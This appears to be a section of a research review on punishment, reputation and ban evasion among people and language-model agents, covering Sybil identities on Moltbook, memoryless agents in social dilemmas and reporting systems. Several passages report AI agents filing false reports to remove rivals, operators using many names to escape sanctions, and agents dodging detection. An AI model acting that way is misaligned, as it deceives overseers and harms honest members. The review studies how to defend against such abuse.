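A group may be able to recognise offenders under a new name if they keep their old habits, and so avoid punishing honest newcomers. *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013) reports such a proposal for file-sharing networks. Wikipedia provides evidence on how well this might work, because anyone can open an account there and moderators record which accounts they have traced to the same user.

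Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, used these records to study 8,551 users who opened a new account after a ban. Half returned within about five days, but the delay varied greatly. The original accounts had typically been active for 18 days before the ban. The new ones typically lasted three and a half days, though 31.8% lasted longer than the accounts they replaced.

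The users who lasted longer chose usernames less like their old ones and swore slightly less than before, though they often returned to the same pages. The ban taught them to avoid detection but did not change what they wanted to do.

These figures cover only users who misbehaved again and whom moderators caught a second time. They leave out people who returned and behaved well, and those nobody recognised. The second group may be large. Niverthi and colleagues cite figures from the discussion site Reddit suggesting that its moderators identify only about 10% of people who evade bans.

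Niverthi and colleagues then trained a program to recognise returning users from their writing and the pages they edited. After only three edits, it would rate a returning user as more suspicious than an honest newcomer about 85% of the time.

That would still produce many false accusations if few newcomers were returning offenders. For example, a program of roughly this quality might catch 70% of returning offenders and wrongly flag 20% of honest newcomers. If 100 of 5,000 newcomers were returning offenders, it would catch 70 of them and flag 980 innocent people. A group that distrusted only the flagged newcomers would distrust a fifth of the honest ones instead of all of them, but it would miss 30 offenders.

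Software agents may be harder to recognise by their habits than people are. People have to make an effort to change how they write, but an operator can change an agent's style by editing its prompt or switching to another model. Unrelated agents that run on the same model may also write alike, so a program that matches agents by their habits could attribute one agent's actions to another.

### Many names at once

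In a Sybil attack, one person or program uses many names at once, rather than one at a time like the offenders described so far. Besides escaping punishment, the attacker can use these names to praise itself, outvote honest members or create the appearance of a crowd.

An operator with several names can also make dues ineffective. Suppose it runs two agents in good standing and members can choose their partners. One agent defects against an outsider, gains 1 and returns under a new name. The operator's other agent then collects the dues. The two agents get 0 and 3, instead of the total of 4 they would have received as veterans, so the operator loses 1. Since the next round takes place with probability 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1. Random matching prevents this in Friedman and Resnick's large population, because the two agents would almost never meet.

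Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, summarises the main theoretical results. John Douceur showed that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can't prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no reputation score that treats all names alike can resist such attacks completely, but some scores that treat names differently can. A score might, for example, give more weight to ratings from a few members whom the user already trusts.

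Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became a well-known example of how many identities a few people can create. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, and other journalists reported that 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million agents. The comparison comes from *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the security company Wiz describes finding the site's database open to anyone. Moltbook had advertised 1.5 million registered agents, and Wiz found about 17,000 owners listed in the database, or about 88 agents per owner.

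That average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner ran, because Moltbook did not limit how quickly anyone could register them. NDTV quotes a post in which Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher, wrote that his own agent had just registered 500,000 accounts. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) gives the number as 1 million. If Moltbook's total included a million accounts from this one test, the remaining accounts would average about 29 per owner.

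Many registered Moltbook accounts may never have done anything. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected posts from the site over 40 days up to 9 March and found posts from 120,811 accounts, about 8% of the advertised number.

The number of owners is uncertain too, since one person can have several accounts on X, the social network that Moltbook used to verify owners. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 30.9% of 18,651 owners' X accounts had no followers, which suggests that people created some of them just to pass verification. It also found that 31% of 22,020 agents belonged to groups of three or more with almost the same name.

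*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for more direct signs that one operator controlled several agents, such as identical posts under different names. It found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. None of these signs proves common control, and a careful operator would avoid them all.

Moltbook's members had little punishment to escape. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received any negative votes. The site therefore shows how easily an operator can create names, but not how often agents would use them to avoid punishment.

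## Language-model agents with little or no memory

When a language-model agent restarts under its old name, others may know what it did, but the agent itself doesn't, unlike an offender that changes its name. Punishment can still deter that instance or remove it from the group, but anything the instance learns from being punished is lost at the next restart.

### Deterring an agent that can't remember

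Suppose C, the free-rider in the earlier three-player public goods game, is a language-model agent that restarts after every round and loses its context. A fines C 1 unit for keeping its unit, but the next instance of C has no record of the fine and keeps its unit again. A could fine C every round without changing what C does.

Suppose C's operator now warns every instance, in its prompt, that any member who keeps its unit will lose 1 unit at the end of the round. If A and B contribute, an instance can work out that it will end with 1.5 units by contributing and 1 by free-riding. It needs no memory of an earlier fine, and if the warning works, A never has to spend units on imposing one.

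The fine must also arrive before the instance is replaced. If A fines C a round late, the next instance pays, though it may have done nothing wrong. The current instance has a reason to avoid that fine only if it is instructed to maximize earnings over all rounds, including those played by later instances.

C can't update the rule in its prompt. If A stops fining, C keeps contributing because no instance of C detects the change. If the group starts to punish something else that C does, C keeps doing it and paying the fine until somebody rewrites the prompt.

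Training can have the same effect as a prompt. A model trained to contribute when a fine is likely will do so in the first round after any restart, because restarting doesn't change its weights. Removing C requires neither a prompt nor training, but it protects A and B only until the operator starts another copy of C.

Punishers can forget too, which matters more when the punishment comes in a later round. If A sees C keep its unit and fines C in the same round, A doesn't need to remember the offence. Punishment worked this way in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. But if A can punish C only by refusing to cooperate later, A must remember the offence, and C can exploit A again each time A restarts. If only C forgets, A's refusal still lowers C's payoff, but C doesn't know the reason and may respond as if A had defected first.

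### How much history agents need

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds language-model agents saw in their prompts, from 0 to 80. They used seven open models released between 2023 and 2025. Copies of the same model played one another for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance after each round that the game would continue. They instructed each agent to maximise its total payoff in the long run. There were no fines, so agents could punish only by defecting in later rounds.

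The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game with essentially the payoffs used in this report, along with two other games. In the trust game, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and mutual defection 4, but one of them can get 20 by exploiting the other. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it also takes 2 points from the other. Two players who claim 5 get 5 each, but a player who claims 4 against 5 gets 6 and leaves the other with 2.

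The table shows how often agents cooperated in six of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Rounds visible | 0 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma** | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma** | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, public goods** | 0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B, public goods** | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
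| **Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma** | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| **Llama-4-Scout-17B, traveler's dilemma** | 35.2% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 100% |

Most models usually defected when they saw no history. In the public goods game, six of the seven contributed at most 11% of the time. They defected even though the standard prompt stated that the other player would see each action in future rounds. An agent that saw no history could reasonably guess that its partner saw none either.

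A little history made a large difference. When agents could see one past round of the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the history grew longer. Some of these declines were small. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game, for example, fell from 37.8% with two rounds of history to 34.8% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or higher with two or more rounds of history. GPT-OSS-120B appears in both groups, so the effect depends on the game as well as the model.

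Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to how long agents can see a past defection. A pair that sees only the last two rounds has a clean record after two rounds of cooperation, while a pair that sees the last 80 needs 80 rounds, and any retaliation in that time adds more defections to the record. Forgetting therefore works like the amnesties in Ellison's model, except that nobody has to announce it. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Shuangmei Ma and colleagues, in which a very long memory made people cooperate less.

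Agents with short memories may still be able to deter defection, because two rounds of retaliation are enough in this prisoner's dilemma when the game is very likely to continue. Forgetting can also break up harmful cooperation, as it did when Cahyono's colluding pairs lost their memories.

### Testing the effect of old defections

Long histories might do harm simply because they lengthen the prompt. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares this with the two ordinary histories.

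| Model | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds | Last 2 rounds and 78 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| **Llama-4-Scout-17B** | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

Prompt length can't explain the decline, because cooperation recovered while the length stayed the same. The invented rounds also worked better than forgetting in all five models, so a record of past cooperation seems to encourage more cooperation. But invented rounds would also hide a real offender from its victims, and the experiment included no agent instructed to exploit the others.

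In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when given an invented history of only mutual cooperation, and 3.1% when the history mixed mutual cooperation with mutual defection. The two Llama models cooperated almost always with either history.

Liu and colleagues then retrained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen because they considered future rounds, whatever decision followed. With 80 rounds visible, the retrained model's contributions rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in the three games outside the training, for instance from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. However, 98% of such reasoning ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have just learned to cooperate whatever happens. Copies of a model that always cooperates would do well with one another, but a defector could exploit them in every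 round.

In a further test, agents gave their decisions without first reasoning in writing, which often prevented the decline. With 80 rounds of the trust game visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time with reasoning and 100% without it. Gemma-3-12B was one exception. With the same amount of history, it contributed to the public good 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

Reasoning also affected cooperation when agents had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated at least 87% of the time without reasoning. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 99.9% of the time without reasoning and 2.7% with it. A tendency to cooperate can therefore come entirely from training, but a model may abandon it after working through the payoffs. In the trust game, all seven models cooperated less than 15% of the time when they had no history, with or without reasoning.

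Forgetting can put an agent at a disadvantage if others remember. Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B agents play a public goods game in groups where one agent could see two rounds of history and two others could see 80. The agent with the short memory contributed 37.7% of the time and the others 5%. Since each contribution transfers value from the giver to the whole group, the agent with the short memory earned about 0.33 units less per round than each of the others. Short memory increased cooperation more when every agent had it.

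### Choosing whether to have punishment

Agents that can't recognise past offenders can still fine free-riders immediately, if they are willing to pay to do so. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* with groups of seven copies of the same model. Before each of 15 rounds, every agent chose between an institution whose members could reward and punish one another and one without sanctions.

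Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its institution's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. Members of the sanctioning institution had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewards or punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

If all seven agents join the sanctioning institution, a member gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them. If the other six each spend one token on punishing that member, it loses 18 tokens, so the group could deter free-riding with little spending by each punisher. Agents saw the last five rounds, but the software gave the other members new labels every round, so no agent could track a particular offender across rounds.

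The table compares the models with people in a similarly designed 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The last five rows show reasoning models.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
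| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The researchers defined free-riding as contributing 5 tokens or less. None of the four conventional models did this, but agents running o1-mini did so 69% of the time, and their groups gradually stopped contributing and abandoned the sanctioning institution. With low or medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. With high effort it switched between cooperation and defection, as o1-preview did, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

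People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Rewards have an advantage in this game because they only move tokens from one member to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. But a group that relies on rewards must keep giving them, while a credible threat of punishment uses no tokens as long as everyone contributes.

The conventional models' groups contained no free-riders, so their low punishment rates don't show that these models would tolerate one. o1-mini also gave more rewards than punishments, which is a stronger sign of reluctance to punish, although most of its agents had chosen the institution that allowed neither.

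These results alone can't show that reasoning reduces cooperation, because the two types of model differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence because they switched reasoning on and off in the same model. They found that its effect varied from game to game. Piedrahita and colleagues ran their tests between January and March 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Punishing the wrong members

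Even agents willing to punish may choose the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compares six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, with people in the standard public goods experiment. Members had 20 tokens a round and, in one version, could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. This option raised people's contributions but lowered the models' contributions.

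| | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3.0 | 15.2 | |
| **0.5 billion parameters** | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| **1.5 billion** | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| **3 billion** | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| **7 billion** | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| **14 billion** | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
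| **32 billion** | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

At 1.5 billion parameters, agents received about 0.62 more units of punishment for each extra token they contributed. The models showed almost no tendency to punish more after being punished themselves, which is further evidence that revenge was not the reason they punished high contributors. Of the three models that targeted high contributors, the smallest and the largest did so from the first round, while the 7-billion-parameter model began by punishing low contributors and switched to high contributors later.

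The word "punishment" might also have influenced the models. The study tested this by calling the same action a deduction, a fee or an assignment of points, but no label consistently produced higher contributions.

The evidence about whom the models punished is weak, because the pattern changed with model size and prompt wording. The software also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data show. The evidence that punishment didn't raise contributions is more consistent, since the result was the same at all six model sizes.

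One possible reason is that the smaller models hardly adjusted to what others did. In a separate test, each model was told how much the other members would contribute and asked for its own contribution. When the others' average rose by 10 tokens, the 1.5-billion model gave only 1 or 2 tokens more. The 32-billion model gave 5 to 7 more, much like people who match others' contributions. But the 32-billion model still gained nothing from the option to punish, even though it responded to others in this way and punished low contributors.

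Results from other models are mixed. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, punishment helped only the Claude groups. Anagnou and Salge note that Claude agents punished sparingly, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. Anagnou and Salge also describe a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish those who failed to punish cheats, which should discourage second-order free-riding. When prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished cheats. Horiguchi and colleagues attribute this to agents treating the punishment as a disruption of order.

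### Putting the norm in the prompt

Operators can specify in a prompt whom a model should punish and when, instead of relying on the model's own tendency to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested such prompts with eight agents running Llama-3-70B. The agents met in groups of four and split the bill for a meal. Each could order a cheap dish or an expensive one that the others would mostly pay for.

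The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies. Easy-going cooperators ordered the cheap dish and never punished. Cooperator-punishers ordered the cheap dish and punished anyone who ordered the expensive one. Moralists did the same and also punished anyone who failed to punish. Reluctant cooperators ordered the expensive dish until somebody punished them, then switched to the cheap one. The agents followed these instructions without error.

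After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another randomly chosen agent and could copy that agent's strategy. A formula set the probability of switching at 50% if both had earned the same and at about 88% if the other had earned 2 points more. When the researchers let the model choose the size of the punishment, the reluctant cooperators' strategy took over both populations they tested. When punishing took 1 point from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the target, that strategy disappeared from both.

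The experiment shows that a model can carry out a punishment norm when instructed to, but not that it would choose one, because the formula determined which strategies spread. There were only six runs of ten meals each, and with eight agents and a 50% chance of copying an equally successful strategy, luck could also have strongly affected the results.

The instructions to punish would survive a restart as long as the operator supplied the same prompt. But a reluctant cooperator must remember its punishment to keep cooperating. If it restarted after every ten meals with no record of being punished, it would go back to the expensive dish each time, and the group would have to pay to punish it again.

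A group can also write its own rule and add it to every member's prompt. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents harvest a shared resource that grew back between rounds. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and after each round they proposed rules and voted on them. The software sent the winning text to everyone, so a newcomer or a restarted agent could read the current rule even if it had missed the vote.

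A run ended when the resource collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed. Groups with neither a shared rule nor information about more successful members lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 27.1 for groups with only the rule. The benefit depended heavily on the model. With only the rule, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B groups averaged 32.3. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from punishment, because agents could read the rule as a guide to harvesting as well as a reason to punish.

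Agents that design their own rules may leave out punishment by other members. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs across three environments. They never proposed that one agent should accept a loss to punish another, although one of the games included this action. Instead, they proposed penalties that an overseer or the simulation software would impose. An automated search that evolved rules did produce punishment by members. Penalties from an overseer don't depend on any agent's memory or willingness to accept a loss, but the overseer must find out which agent broke the rule, either by monitoring them all or from other agents' reports.

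## Public records and reporting systems

An agent that restarts with an empty context can look itself up in a public record and learn what it did before. A newcomer can use the same record to find out who has cheated other members. A record can therefore replace the memory lost through resets and turnover, if agents consult it and its entries are accurate and detailed enough to act on.

### What a record has to contain

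A record must show who did what. The students at Purdue did not use a list of everyone's choices until it included identification numbers. Even a name may not be enough to identify a software agent, because an operator can run different code under the same name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the responsible user, the agent's code and a registered identity to which penalties attach. It notes that older reputation systems assumed that identities were stable.

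Entries also need supporting evidence. *AgentValve* (2026) describes public registries of AI agents that have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Feedback there rarely includes evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent, and anyone can manipulate the scores at very low cost. Popularity is a poor substitute for evidence. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook against a written standard. The ratings were almost uncorrelated with the agents' karma, the site's own score (r = 0.02).

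An agent's good record in one activity may be a poor guide to its competence in another. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, an attacker used its record in one skill to win tasks requiring another. This raised the average gap in competence between the chosen agent and the best one from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes separate reputations for separate contexts, which would limit an agent's ability to use its record in one context to gain trust in another.

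### Telling a punisher from an offender

Suppose A, B and C meet in pairs and play the usual prisoner's dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects). A public list shows how often each has defected. In round 1, C defects against B, who cooperates. In round 2, A meets C, sees one defection on C's record and defects in response. In round 3, B meets A and sees one defection on A's record, the same as A saw on C's. B can either punish A, who then suffers for having punished C, or excuse A, in which case the same rule means A should have excused C.

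The list also gives A the wrong incentives. With these payoffs, A gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. Each extra defection on the list lowers A's later payoff by an amount that doesn't depend on what its partner did. If that loss is more than 1, A does better to cooperate even with C, who then goes unpunished. If it is less than 1, A does better to defect against everybody.

Adding the partner's action solves the problem only if C defects in round 2. A's record then shows a defection against a defector, and C's shows a defection against a cooperator. But if C's operator restarts it after round 1, the new instance may be unaware of the offence and cooperate with A. In that case, A's justified defection looks exactly like C's original one. To prevent this, C must read its own record before it plays, or the record must also show whether each partner was in good standing at the time.

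### Simple records in large, changing populations

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) identifies which records can sustain cooperation when members come and go. In its model, players from a very large population meet in random pairs and see only each other's records. A fixed share of players leaves each round, and newcomers with blank records replace them. Records sometimes contain mistakes. The paper focuses on equilibria in which players strictly prefer to follow the rules, and examines whether nearly everyone can cooperate when lives are long and mistakes are rare.

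They found that a record of both players' actions is enough to sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. Players in good standing cooperate with one another and defect against anyone in bad standing. Players in bad standing always defect, and they return to good standing after a set number of rounds of mutual defection.

A player loses good standing whenever its record shows that one player cooperated and the other defected. In the example, C loses good standing, but so does B, the victim, because B's record looks the same as that of a player who knowingly cooperated with an offender instead of punishing it. The rule thus deters second-order free-riding but also penalises some innocent victims, which does little harm if offences are rare.

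A record of only a player's own actions is much weaker. With the payoffs used here, Clark and colleagues prove that the only strict equilibrium is for everyone to always defect. Cooperation becomes possible if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Suppose a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 3 and its victim gets −1.5 instead of 0. Defecting then gains 0.5 against a cooperator and 2.5 against a defector. A later penalty worth 1 would stop A from exploiting cooperators, but A would still defect against C to defend itself.

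In general, write g for the gain from defecting against a cooperator and l for the gain from defecting against a defector, both divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Here g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, while in the usual game both are 1. Records of players' own actions can support almost full cooperation if g is less than l and either g is less than 1 or l is greater than g + g². (This result also assumes that two players never settle for an outcome when another would suit both better and neither would want to depart from it.)

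The strategies behind that result are complicated. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) analyzes a simpler rule in which two players cooperate only if each has fewer than K recorded defections. The rule works only if g is less than l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, it can keep at most about 71% of players cooperating when lives are long and mistakes are rare.

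An easier solution is to let players refuse to interact. Suppose A can walk away from C instead of defecting, and both then get less than they would from mutual cooperation. A then has no selfish reason to walk away from a cooperator. The record can ignore refusals and count only defections, so A isn't mistaken for a defector like C. Many software agents could do this by declining a trade or a task.

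All these results assume that players can't tamper with their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models players who can erase individual entries about themselves, as a restaurant might by bribing a customer to delete a bad review. Players can then always keep their records from getting worse, so they cooperate only to improve them. Once a player's record is as good as it can be, the player has no reason to cooperate. If players live long enough, most reach that point, and cooperation almost disappears. Some cooperation can survive at intermediate lifespans, but only if players gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

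A cruder way to erase a record is to take a new name. Clark and colleagues mention this as a possible extension but don't analyse it. Newcomers in the good-standing scheme begin in good standing and owe no dues that would discourage offenders from starting again.

### Learning how to judge others

Researchers have often given learning agents a fixed rule for assigning reputations. Under one well-known rule, Stern Judging, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. If agent C has a bad reputation, agent A would earn a good one by defecting against C, even if C had forgotten its offence and cooperated.

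Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn their own standards instead. Each agent has a fixed place on a grid and plays social dilemmas with its four neighbours. One policy decides whether to cooperate, and another decides how to rate the neighbours. An agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of its neighbours' ratings. It affects the agent's training through the formula

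adjusted reward = r × [β + (1 − β)P]

where r is what the agent earned in the games and β sets how much of that reward is safe from a bad reputation. With β = 0.5, an agent that earns 4 points keeps all 4 if its reputation is 1, but only 2.4 if its reputation is 0.2.

The agents learn to rate by a method that resembles opponent shaping. After the neighbours have updated their policies in response to the ratings, each agent adjusts its ratings based on what it now earns. Ren and colleagues report that this made cooperation more common and more stable in several dilemmas, partly because cooperators formed clusters. Disagreement between neighbours about the same agent helped cooperation in some dilemmas and hindered it in others. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites earlier theory in which private disagreement destabilises some otherwise stable rules for judging others, a problem that a single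 public record avoids.

A side effect of the formula is that a bad reputation can protect an agent that is losing points. For example, an agent that cooperates while four neighbours exploit it may earn −2 points, but a reputation of 0.2 would shrink that loss to 1.2.

The designers also give agents their reason to care about reputation, because the formula directly changes rewards during training. A deployed agent with fixed weights would care only if a bad reputation changed how others treated it or if it were instructed to care. When an episode ended, the ratings would be erased, but each agent would keep its learned way of rating others. Because agents can't move or change names, the experiment doesn't show whether the learned standards would withstand whitewashing.

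### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Language models can read a record without special training, but they don't necessarily use it well. Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. They tested six models and told each to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each possible combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

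In one mechanism, the same players met repeatedly. In the reputation versions, partners changed every round, and each model saw its partner's recent games and, in some versions, the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, and so on. In both the repeated and reputation games, play continued with probability δ = 0.8 and the history covered three rounds. Another mechanism let models delegate their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated. Models could also sign a contract that moved points between players depending on what each did. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

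The table puts payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common over 1,000 steps. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because partners kept changing.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
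|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fixed partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: partner's own games | 0.32 | |
| Reputation: earlier partners' games too | 0.23 | |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation, but reputation helped least. Extra information about earlier partners should help a model tell A from C, but it did not raise payoffs. The gap between the two reputation versions is smaller than the margins of error, so the extra information may have made no difference. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better with a shorter history. Contracts and mediators don't need a history because they apply to the current round.

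Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. If models treated newcomers this way in an established group, even an agent that cooperated would gain by changing its name after every round, and an agent that defected would gain more.

But the experiment doesn't quite show that. All players started together, so models met partners without a history only in the first round, when nobody had one. Models may have started out more cooperative and become less so as defections accumulated. A fairer test would introduce one newcomer to a group whose other members already had records.

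In other experiments, agents responded better to reputation. The reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested cooperated much more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, perhaps because a single score is easier to use than a list of past games. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced scores with gossip. In its main game, an agent can pay c to give another agent b, and no pair meets twice. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to strong criticism.

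Self-interested agents have no reason to give without gossip, but truthful gossip can sustain giving if the discount factor is at least c/b. Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models and found that gossip consistently increased cooperation. Groups gradually shut out persistent defectors, and a simple good-or-bad signal could not fully replace the gossip. Agents protected themselves against false gossip by comparing it with their own experience, which an instance without memory couldn't do.

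### When agents file false reports

Clark and colleagues suggest that it should be easy to get people to report what a partner did, since the report doesn't affect the reporter's own record. They overlook competition, which gives an agent a reason to lie if removing a rival would bring it more customers.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this problem in three simulated settings. In one, agents advertised products on social media and competed for votes. In another, chatbots competed for users. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and agents could report one another for breaking them. Runs lasted 15 rounds, and half the agents were bad. Some had been trained on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the settings. Others had prompts that told them to win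 at all costs, and in some versions also suggested or ordered abuse of the reporting system.

At first, any report removed its target for the rest of the run. Among the advertisers and chatbots, the bad agents trained on unrelated data filed many false reports without being told to. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, the same agents mostly reported real violations, because overfishing by others hurt them too. When fishing agents were prompted to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the group within three rounds.

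The researchers then tried four improvements:

- **Checked:** a small language model examines each report before anyone is removed.
- **Backfire:** the same check applies, and a reporter whose report fails it is removed.
- **RepVote:** each agent has a reliability score, and the system checks a target only once the combined scores of those reporting it are high enough.
- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but an agent needs more accurate reports to make up for each further false one.

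With v confirmed reports and f false ones, the reliability score in EscRepVote is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f))

An agent starts with a score of 2/3, just enough for its report alone to trigger a check. One false report lowers the score to 1/3, a second to 1/6 and a third to about 0.10. To get back to 2/3, the agent needs 6 confirmed reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three.

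The increasing penalty limits how many false reports an agent can hide among accurate ones. Under RepVote, an agent that files 300 reports could make 100 of them false and still keep its score at 2/3 or above. If every false report counted three times as much as an accurate one, it could file 42 false reports. Under EscRepVote, it could file only 9.

The table shows how well each system separated agents that broke the rules from those that didn't. A value of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. "Trained" refers to bad agents that were trained on unrelated harmful data, and "told to abuse" refers to bad agents that were instructed in their prompts to misuse reports.

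| | Advertising: trained | Advertising: told to abuse | Chatbots: trained | Chatbots: told to abuse | Fishing: trained | Fishing: told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove on any report** | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| **Checked** | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| **Backfire** | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| **RepVote** | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
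| **EscRepVote** | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best when bad agents lied constantly, because it removed the liar each time a lie was rejected. It did worse than chance among the chatbots with trained bad agents, because it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, and it came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best system removed good agents at half the rate of the original while removing the same share of bad agents. When advertisers were told only to win, EscRepVote removed about as many bad agents as Backfire by the end, but roughly half as many good ones.

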